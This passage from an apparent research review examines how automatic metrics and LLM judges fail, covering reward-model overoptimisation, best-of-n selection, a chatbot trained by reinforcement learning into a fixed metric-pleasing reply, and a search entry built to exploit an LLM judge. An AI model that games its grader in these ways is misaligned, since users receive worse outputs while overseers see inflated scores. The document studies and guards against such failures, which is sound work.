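One reason may be how a model produces its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward models, which score answers to help train another model. An implicit reward model bases its score on the probability a language model assigns to the answer's exact words. An explicit one computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the answer. In a controlled experiment, the researchers paraphrased answers without changing which were good. Implicit models became extremely inaccurate on the paraphrases, while explicit ones remained perfectly accurate, as did explicit models that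 write out a verdict.

The judges in the shelf-life study also write out a verdict, so this weakness may not apply to them, even though some were trained with DPO, which typically produces implicit reward models. The experiment changed only the wording of answers, whereas a stronger model's answers also contain different errors. It still shows one case where a change of style alone can ruin a metric. Developers can test for this by paraphrasing answers they have already labelled.

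All of these tests use problems with known answers, which everyday evaluation often lacks. In the shelf-life study and in Zhou and colleagues' work, a solution counts as correct if its final result matches the known one. The strong generators in the shelf-life study solved at most half of the problems, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. An essay or a piece of advice has no final result to check, so people would have to label the new answers before anyone could measure RefreshAdvantage. Neither study shows whether judges of such answers become outdated faster or more slowly.

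It is also hard to tell whether a judge needs retraining without labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking a reward model's score distribution, its rejection rate and its disagreements with other verifiers as answers move away from its training data. These signals are easy to collect and can show that something has changed. But a falling rejection rate can mean that the answers have improved or, as with Zhou and colleagues' verifiers, that their mistakes have become harder to detect. Tracking disagreements helps little if the verifiers all miss the same mistakes. A modest sample of the newest answers, checked by people or against known results, can show which explanation is right, and the team can reuse it to compare the old judge with a retrained one.

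## Systems optimised against the metric that grades them

The strong models' answers in the shelf-life study were harder to judge, but nobody had chosen them for their scores. When developers select or train for high scores, the outputs can differ greatly from those in the validation set, even when the same system produced both.

### How selection favours upward errors

Suppose a metric's score M is an output's true quality Q plus an error E, and that over a system's ordinary outputs, Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, with variance 1 for Q and 0.25 for E. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

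If a system draws n outputs for the same input and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner is typically both better than average and overrated by the metric. Its expected score is √1.25 times a_n, the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that such a score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, here 4 to 1, so the winner's expected error is 0.22 times a_n. For large n, a_n approaches √(2 log n), a fact that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The expected error therefore grows ever more slowly as n increases, but it has no upper limit.

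| Outputs drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | True quality with a rare blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | −0.83 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.00 |

With bell-curve errors alone, true quality keeps rising with more draws, although the score exaggerates the gain. The last column adds a blind spot: one output in 1,000 is fluent nonsense with a true quality of −3, which the metric scores at 6. Ten draws include such an output only 1% of the time, but 1,000 draws include one 63% of the time, and it is then almost always selected. True quality peaks at under 100 draws and then falls sharply, while the score continues to rise.

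Validation would probably miss this. A set of 500 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of containing no example of the blind spot. Even without a blind spot, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is typically in the top 0.1% of scores, and a set of 500 ordinary outputs contains an average of only 0.5 outputs from that range. Validation therefore provides very little evidence about how the metric behaves at the high scores that optimisation reaches.

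### Search results reordered by their own evaluator

One example from search evaluation is Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) presented it as an open-source reproduction of a method used at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and reported high correlations on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. The 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes answers from retrieved passages, then used Umbrela alongside human assessors. Each entry, called a run, listed 100 passages for each of 301 queries. The organisers ranked the runs by Umbrela's judgements and by the human assessors', found a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings, and concluded that Umbrela's judgements could replace human ones.

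In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if every entrant adopted Umbrela. They sorted the passages in each run by Umbrela's official grades, using the original order to break ties. They then scored the re-sorted runs once with Umbrela's grades and once with human grades, and compared the top 60 of the 75 systems.

The measure was NDCG, which adds up the grades of the listed passages, giving less weight to those further down. It then divides the sum by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

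| | Original runs | Runs reordered by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between Umbrela and people | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems they order differently | 8% | 18% |

The reordering improved the systems' results under human labels, so it helped searchers. But Umbrela's labels and human labels disagreed on more than twice as many pairs of systems as before. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under Umbrela's labels, which suggests almost no room for improvement, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

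A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose Umbrela grades three passages A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and people grade them 1, 3 and 0. The table gives NDCG for three orderings of the passages, dividing the grade in second place by log₂3 and the grade in third place by 2.

| Order | NDCG by Umbrela's grades | NDCG by people's grades |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (a system's original order) | 0.68 | 0.59 |
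| A, B, C (the same system, reordered by Umbrela) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C (another system) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Umbrela correctly grades C as useless, so moving C to the bottom helps people too. But Umbrela also overrates A, and the reordered list puts A first. When the same grades are used to score the list, this mistake raises the list's score, and it beats the list that people prefer. A reordered run's order is already perfect by Umbrela's grades, so it can lose points only if it has failed to retrieve passages that Umbrela rates highly.

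Disagreement probably also increased because giving 60 systems the same final stage makes them more alike, and closely matched systems are harder to rank with any metric. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Clarke and Dietz (2024) report that tau among the top 20 systems was already only 0.51 on the original runs and fell to 0.44 after reordering. Among the top 5 reordered systems it was −0.40, but a random ranking of five systems does at least that badly about a quarter of the time, and people had judged only 27 of the queries. Reordering every run with an equally good tool unrelated to Umbrela would show how much of the extra disagreement comes from similarity alone. Similarity can't explain why scores rose from about 0.7 to above 0.95, though.

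Two real entries from Clarke's team confirm that a higher rank under a language-model judge can occur with or without a real improvement, and that the judge's ranking alone can't distinguish the two cases. The team designed one entry to exploit the automatic evaluation. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. This entry came 5th under Umbrela but 28th under human assessment, and the team did not need Umbrela's exact prompt to create it. For the other entry, the team used a language model to reorder the track's baseline run, which moved it from 7th to 3rd under Umbrela and from 9th to 4th under human assessment.

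The experiment is consistent with the high agreement on the original runs, few of which used a language-model evaluator. But it gives reason to doubt that the agreement will last, which is the concern behind the "Old Systems" warning. Reordering with Umbrela takes few resources and helps users, so good developers have strong reason to do it. Clarke and Dietz predict that the correlation will deteriorate as the practice spreads.

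### A chatbot with one reply for every conversation

A system trained on a metric's scores can move much further from ordinary outputs than one that only reorders existing passages. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, using the chatbot Blenderbot and six learned metrics that score a reply based on the conversation so far, without a reference reply.

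Deriu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot to score highly on each metric. Blenderbot produced a reply, the metric scored it, and training made the reply more likely if its score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. They ran this ten times for each metric on each of three collections of conversations, with 7,500 updates per run, and examined the highest-scoring run.

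In 13 of the 18 combinations, they describe the result as a fixed reply that ignores the conversation. With the metric MAUDE and a collection of everyday conversations, the chatbot learned to answer, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply averaged 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for human replies. In the other five combinations, the chatbot copied parts of the conversation or inserted words from it into a template.

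The next table gives results for PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which speakers get to know each other. The correlations are Spearman correlations with human ratings of replies written by people and by several chatbots.

| Metric | Correlation with people | Human replies | Blenderbot before training | Fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval version | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.977 |
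| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.933 |
| USR, masked-word version | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.852 |
| BlenderLM | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.250 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.813 |

Only MAUDE scored the fixed reply below human replies on average, and only slightly. The retrieval version of USR correlated best with human judgements but still scored a fixed reply about loving music above human replies, so a high correlation did not make a metric robust. The reply that ATT scored highest was a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words.

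The replies were not entirely fixed in some cases. One reply made up about 70% or more of the outputs in only 8 of the 13 combinations, and Deriu and colleagues identified the strategy by hand in the other 5, including those for BlenderLM and ATT in the table. They did not collect human ratings of the fixed replies. People might well accept "what do you like to do in your spare time?" as an answer in many single conversations. Its main fault is that the chatbot always says it, which a metric that scores one conversation at a time cannot detect.

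Copying can't be excused in the same way. Deriu and colleagues tested it by returning the conversation as the reply. On the everyday conversations, this scored 0.811 on the masked-word version of USR, about twice the human average of 0.409. ATT was the only metric that did not reward copying. The chatbots used in the validation presumably copied too little for the correlations to reveal this weakness, much as the summaries in earlier tests did not separate copying from faithfulness.

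### How far a reward model can be pushed

These experiments compare a system before and after optimisation. To find when more optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to measure true quality at many stages, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much to use at every stage. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

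They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. To measure how far the optimised system has moved from the original, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score starting from 0, the curves that fitted the results were

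best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy's size and the amount of training data it had. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the score would peak at 1.0 when n was about 150 and drop to 0.66 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

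The two constants correspond roughly to the two kinds of error in the table of draws. Independent, well-behaved noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, where a pattern the proxy learned no longer holds. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after longer answers stopped being better.

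Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed or reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than guessing. A stronger language model did not exploit the proxy faster. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly encouraging about future systems, but only two model sizes were tested. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not apply to a system that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

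One common precaution, penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning, had the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the training settings. They expect a greater benefit from fresh labels. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and retrain the proxy on fresh labels between stages, the formula predicts a gain of βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

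The gold model makes such precise curves possible, but it is also the study's main weakness. It is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. An answer that both overrate would count as good, so real quality could start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods such as direct preference optimisation, even though they learn from preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

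Aouad and colleagues investigated how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe with a clean formula. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation only risks harm. They tested the data half of this formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the best gold score over values of n up to 8,192.

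The square root of log M fitted the smallest proxy's results with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990, and the difference was not significant. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. Either way, more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. These labels again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

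Researchers have also tried to make selection safer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from this problem when n is large, and works with a softer version that does not always take the top-scoring answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a selection rule based on pessimism, which means trusting a high estimate less where the model has little experience. In its experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious rule kept improving. Such a rule should help with outputs that look unusual, like ATT's exclamation marks, but it seems less likely to catch a wrong date in an otherwise normal sentence.

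### Optimisation as a test of the metric

Since optimisation finds outputs that a metric overrates, researchers can also use it to discover the metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this for COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Unlike the makers of a challenge set, they did not have to decide in advance which faults to look for.

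Amrhein and Sennrich trained a translation model for each direction between English and German and generated 100 varied translations of each sentence. They scored every translation with COMET, using each of the others in turn as the reference, and selected the one with the highest average score. This method is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and developers also use it to improve translations. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed wrong numbers and names in the selected translations. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band.

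They then counted such faults automatically on about 1,000 sentences in each direction. The table gives F1 scores, which are highest when a translation has all the right numbers or names and no others. Beam search, the usual way of producing a translation, uses no metric.

| Method of choosing the translation | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
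|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The automatic count flags some correct translations as errors, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number errors by hand. They confirmed errors in 4.4% of numbers in output optimised for BLEU, 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version, even though the 2021 version was trained on professional MQM ratings.

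This setup is unusual because COMET compared translations with other machine translations instead of a good reference. COMET may have failed to penalise wrong numbers only because those machine translations contained many other errors. To check, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one thing in each of a set of good machine translations and used COMET to score them against two human translations. In German-to-English, replacing a number lowered the score by 0.11, while replacing a noun lowered it by 0.50. The weakness therefore remained with human references, although COMET penalised wrong numbers more than it had with machine ones.

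An earlier test at WMT had not revealed this weakness, because COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Like a pass on DEMETR, that result did not show whether the penalty for wrong numbers was large enough. In a search over 100 candidates, the penalty has to outweigh anything else that raises the faulty translation's score, such as smoother wording.

Retraining COMET on damaged translations only partly fixed the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich took about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers or names, lowered their ratings, and added them to COMET's 640,000 training examples. The retrained metric, in the last row of the table, improved in all four columns, most of all with names in German. But in each column it still did worse than BLEU, chrF++ or both. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers too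 similarly for a little extra training to separate them.

The retrained versions' average system-level correlation with human judgments stayed within 0.006 of the original's. Ordinary validation thus showed almost no sign of either the defect or the improvement.

A search can only find faults that its generator produces. These translation models, trained on data from 2018, sometimes got numbers wrong, so some of the candidates COMET scored contained wrong numbers. A better translation model might not make these mistakes, and the same search would then find other weaknesses or none. Reinforcement learning explores more widely, as it did with Deriu and colleagues' chatbot, but much of what it finds is gibberish that no developer would release. To find the faults that matter in practice, the search should optimise about as hard as developers will, on the newest system available, and people should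 read the outputs it selects.

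## Designing a validation for systems that do not exist yet

Before adopting a metric, a team cannot test it on the outputs of future systems, but it can arrange current outputs so that the test resembles the move to better systems, and plan to check the metric again when those systems arrive. Most of that arranging needs only existing ratings.

### Start from the intended use

Ranking systems, picking the best of several outputs and reporting a pass rate each require different evidence, so the team should first write down which it wants to do and how large an error it can tolerate. If a metric's score for each system can be off by up to 5 points, it can confirm a 20-point improvement but cannot show which of two systems 2 points apart is better.

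A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by as much as 15 points. It can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's, so in the worst case the ranking is guaranteed only when the gap exceeds 30 points. For leading models a few points apart, a guarantee would require agreement above 99%.

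Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models' answers against its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge gives A 95%, because A repeats 15 of its 20 mistakes, and gives B 85%, because B repeats only 5. Real models' mistakes seldom overlap this neatly, but when they used Llama-3 70B, which answers 79% of a standard knowledge test correctly, to mark ten leading models on that test, the ranking changed a great deal.

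### Hold out whole systems

If a team splits its rated outputs at random, every system appears in both the training and the test set, and a metric can do well by learning patterns specific to each system. Holding out whole systems prevents this. With 20 rated systems, the team can use five splits, each training the metric on 16 systems and testing it on the other 4, so that each system is in the test set once. Models from one family should be in the same test set, because they may make the same mistakes.

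The team should then train on the 16 oldest systems and test on the 4 newest, and separately train on the 16 weakest and test on the 4 strongest. The results can differ because a new system may be small and cheap, and so not among the strongest. A team that buys a finished metric can't retrain it, but can still test it on systems released after its training ratings were collected.

Agreement normally drops somewhat in these tests, because the strongest systems differ less in quality and removing systems leaves fewer ratings to train on. The team can use two controls from earlier studies: a copy of the metric trained on a random sample of the same size, as with ADEM, and a metric not trained on ratings, like the untrained judges in the shelf-life study.

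Four systems make only six pairs, so these tests are weak evidence of how well a judge ranks systems and better evidence of how well it scores single outputs. The inputs should be new too, because a judge may have memorized the problems it was trained on.

For their benchmark, Scialom and Hill chose ratings of both older and state-of-the-art systems, and of both summarisers that copy from the source and ones that reword it. This variety makes it harder for a metric to do well by suiting only one kind of system. An average across all the systems can still hide a failure on the newest ones, so the team validating a metric should report results for those separately.

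### Test sets that only look new

A newer collection of ratings may still overlap with the metric's training data. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings of image captions that were published with the learned metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl. The later collections reused images and ratings from the earlier ones.

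Zhang and colleagues compared image pixels and caption text, because the same image can have different file names. The Spica training set, which is used to train Pearl, contains 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set, and the Nebula training set contains 50.2%. The copies nearly always have the same human scores, so training on either set exposes a metric to many of the answers to the Polaris test.

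To measure the effect, they retrained Pearl three times on the published Spica data and three times without the duplicates. Its average Kendall's tau on Polaris, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.3 to 57.6. Removing data can weaken a metric for other reasons, so they also calculated the change separately for duplicated captions and for the others. The last column leaves out captions with the lowest possible human score.

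| Polaris test ratings | Share of the test set | Pearl's gain from the published data | Gain above the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image and caption in training | 68% | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Same image, different caption | 23% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Image not in training | 9% | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Memorisation is by far the most likely reason that the gain is about 5 points larger on duplicated captions than on unseen images. The gain on duplicated captions also grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4, while scores for the other captions hardly changed. When Zhang and colleagues removed the same number of similar ratings but left the duplicates in, Pearl kept its whole advantage on the duplicated captions.

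DENEB's extra gain on duplicates was only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The gain may be small partly because Spica lists a duplicated caption once for each person who rated it, 6.4 times on average, while Nebula lists it once with the mean score. A team that finds duplicates can therefore learn how much they inflate the result only by retraining without them.

Each paper that introduced one of these metrics tested it on sets that hardly overlapped its training data. Overlap becomes a problem when someone tests a metric from one collection on another to see whether it generalises. Pearl came 12th among the metrics that Zhang and colleagues ranked on Polaris when it was trained without the duplicates, but it would almost certainly have come first if it had been trained on the published data. The memorised ratings would not help it score captions from a future system.

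### Break the average down

The same audit shows why a team should report agreement by quality band. About 24% of the Polaris test ratings have the lowest score, mostly because the caption does not belong to the image. A metric gets credit for putting these captions below the others, and separately for putting the others in the right order. Zhang and colleagues prove that tau is exactly a weighted sum of the two:

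τ = w₁(2A − 1) + w₂τ_above

Here A is the AUROC for separating the lowest-scored captions from the rest, and τ_above is the tau among the rest. The weights depend only on the test set, and for Polaris they are about 0.45 and 0.55.

Recent metrics have an A of about 0.96, which contributes 0.45 × 0.92, or 0.41, to the total. That is some 70% of the best metric's total. The metrics differ by more than 10 points in how well they order the better captions, but a 10-point difference changes the total by only 5.5 points. Developers of captioning systems will care mainly about the better captions, since a good system rarely describes the wrong picture.

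The choice of metric can depend on the band. CLIP-S, which compares a caption with the image, beats the word-matching metric BLEU-1 on all three recent test sets, but BLEU-1 does better once the lowest-scored captions are removed.

If raters have marked errors, as in MQM, the team can also report agreement by error type, computing it separately for outputs whose worst error is a wrong number, a missing phrase or a clumsy sentence. Groups for rare errors may contain only a few outputs, which is useful to know.

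A trivial predictor then shows how much of the agreement can be achieved without judging quality. In summarisation, the length of copied passages performed as well as one learned metric. Scialom and Hill report length, repetition and the share of words not found in the source alongside the proper metrics on every task. On Polaris and Spica, a text comparison that does not use the image could distinguish captions whose only rating was the lowest score from all other captions, with an AUROC of 0.98.

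Zhang and colleagues also tried a somewhat stronger baseline, ridge regression, which fits one weighted sum to the outputs of pretrained models. It ranked 4th on each of the recent test sets, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl, though several of the gaps were too small to be certain. Part of its lead came from a newer image model. With the same inputs as Polos, it did about as well, so Polos's more elaborate network added no consistent benefit.

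A team comparing several metrics should also check that its test set can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement and recalculating the difference between two metrics each time. Among Polos, DENEB and Pearl, eight of nine differences were statistically significant on three older benchmarks, but only one of nine was on the recent sets.

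### Search for faults and set a date

The team should add a challenge set of outputs with known faults and check whether each fault lowers the score, and by how much. The faults should be ones that matter for the intended use, such as wrong doses in medical text or wrong dates in news.

The team should also run an optimisation probe on its newest system. People compare the candidate with the highest metric score out of many with an ordinary output from the same system, without knowing which is which. If the chosen candidate scores much higher but people don't find it better, the metric is unsafe for selection or training, though it may still rank systems that don't use it for either purpose.

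Before seeing any results, the team should also decide when it will collect new human labels. Otherwise it will be tempted to question the metric only when it is disappointed by a score. A sensible plan is to collect labels at fixed intervals, and sooner if a system scores above every system in the validation set, developers begin optimising against the metric, or a different kind of model appears. If the metric is less accurate on the new labels, the team can retrain it on them.

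| Check | Failure it can reveal | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole systems | The metric has learned particular systems' habits | Faults that no current system makes |
| Hold out the newest and the strongest systems | Agreement fell over the latest step of progress | A larger change later |
| Search for duplicates | The metric has memorised test ratings | Overlap with undisclosed pretraining data |
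| Report by error type and quality band | A good average hides poor agreement on good outputs | Errors that raters did not mark |
| Compare with a trivial predictor | The metric mostly follows length or copying | A cue that nobody measured |
| Challenge set | The penalty for a known fault is too small | Faults its makers did not imagine |
| Optimisation probe | The metric overrates some unusual outputs | Faults the probed system cannot produce |
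| Fresh human sample | The metric's error rates have changed | Rare faults, and the next generation of systems |

### The fresh human sample

When a new system arrives, the most direct check is to draw a random sample of its outputs, have people label them, and compare the labels with the metric's verdicts. If the true agreement rate is a and people label n outputs, the standard error of the measured rate is

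√(a(1 − a)/n)

With 83% agreement on 200 labels, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/200), or about 2.7 points, so the team would know the rate to within about 5 points. That is enough to detect a large drop, but not a slip from 83% to 80%. Halving the uncertainty would take 800 labels.

*DefaultShift* (2026) includes a check of this kind. It tested an automatic colour reader against human labels on 300 images from an ordinary image generator and two accelerated versions of it. On images with a clear answer, the reader was right 93.3% of the time for the ordinary generator and 89.5% and 90.7% for the accelerated versions. The larger drop, 3.8 points, has a 95% interval from a gain of 4.6 points to a loss of 12.0. The check found no evidence that the reader works less well on images from the accelerated versions, but it could easily have missed a loss of several points.

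Overall agreement can also rise while one kind of verdict becomes unreliable, so the team should estimate both error rates: f, the share of correct outputs that the metric rejects, and p, the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. A strong system makes p hard to measure because it produces few incorrect outputs. If 95% of outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 will include about 10 incorrect ones, and the standard error on a p of 17% will be about 12 points.

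### Correcting a reported score

Once the team knows f and p, it can correct the metric's pass rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for GenEval's reported score, r, gives the true share of correct outputs, h:

h = (r − p)/(1 − f − p)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels.

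With the rates estimated earlier for GenEval (f = 0.172 and p = 0.169), Gemini's reported score of 0.754 becomes 0.585/0.659, or 0.89. People gave it a score of 0.93, so the correction removes about three-quarters of the error.

The correction saves less human work than it seems to. Suppose a metric has an f of 0.20 and a p of 0.17, and 93% of a new system's outputs are correct. If people label 200 of them to measure f and p, the corrected score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even with unlimited automatic scores. If the team ignores the metric and uses the share of those 200 outputs that people accepted, the standard error is 1.8 points.

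Lee and colleagues find that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be more than about 85% accurate to beat the plain count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, did well enough, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction is therefore useful mainly when a team measures the error rates once and reuses them for later systems. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the base rate changes, as long as the error rates depend only on whether an output is correct. This is an advantage over several other corrections.

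### Why old error rates may not transfer

A new system's incorrect outputs can be harder to recognise than an older system's, as Zhou and colleagues found with stronger models' solutions. Reusing p from a weaker model would then badly inflate the score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using shared error rates to correct a comparison can make it worse than leaving it uncorrected. He had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

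| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The first two kinds of estimate put the wrong model ahead, and their confidence intervals exclude zero. The cause is the denominator, 1 − f − p, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates avoids a confident wrong answer, but the interval under Mistral Large then runs from −64 to 53 points, too wide to show which model is better.

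Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model and distrusting shared rates when the values differ. This requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. The check can also miss a bad correction. On mathematics, the difference between the two values could have been chance, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

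*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives another example. It estimated what share of the labels in part of an image benchmark were wrong. Correcting two judges' verdicts with their error rates from four other image sets gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while correcting them with rates measured against human labels gave 48%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy, an estimate that lets a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs. A team would still need a way to find the rates in each group.

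### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic scores and does not rely on error rates measured on earlier systems. People score a random sample of the new system's outputs, and the metric scores that sample and a much larger set of the same system's outputs. The team then estimates the system's average human score by taking the metric's average on the larger set and adding the average difference (human score minus metric score) on the labelled sample.

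Suppose the metric passes 76% of 10,000 outputs. On a labelled sample of 200, people accept 93% and the metric passes 75%. The metric's pass rate is 18 points too low on the sample, so we add 18 points to 76% and estimate that people would accept 94% of the full set. This is one point higher than the estimate from the human labels alone, because the metric passed slightly less of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sampled outputs were slightly worse than average.

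A weak metric adds more noise than it removes, so the usual version gives this adjustment a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ(metric's average on the large set − metric's average on the sample)

With a very large unlabelled set, the best λ is the covariance of the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. For a metric with an f of 0.20 and a p of 0.17, on a system that is 93% correct, the best λ is about 0.22 and the estimate becomes 93.2%. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, but the team has to estimate λ from its own sample.

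The method estimates the metric's bias separately for each system, so it stays valid when the outputs change. It requires labels for a random sample of the outputs being graded from each system. It also has trouble correcting for a very poor judge. On the biology answers, Fiedler found that it put the right model ahead, but with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

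### How many labels a judge can save

The benefit depends on ρ, the Pearson correlation between human and metric scores on single outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. In the example above, ρ² is 0.14, so 200 labels are worth at most 233. If only half of the system's outputs were correct and the metric had the same error rates, ρ² would be 0.40 and the labels would be worth up to 332. The metric saves less human work as systems improve, even if its error rates never change.

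Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right on 95. In the most helpful case, the judge catches all 5 wrong answers but also rejects 5 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.47, and each human label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. In the least helpful case, the judge accepts every answer. It is still right on 95 questions, but its verdicts contain no information and save no human labels.

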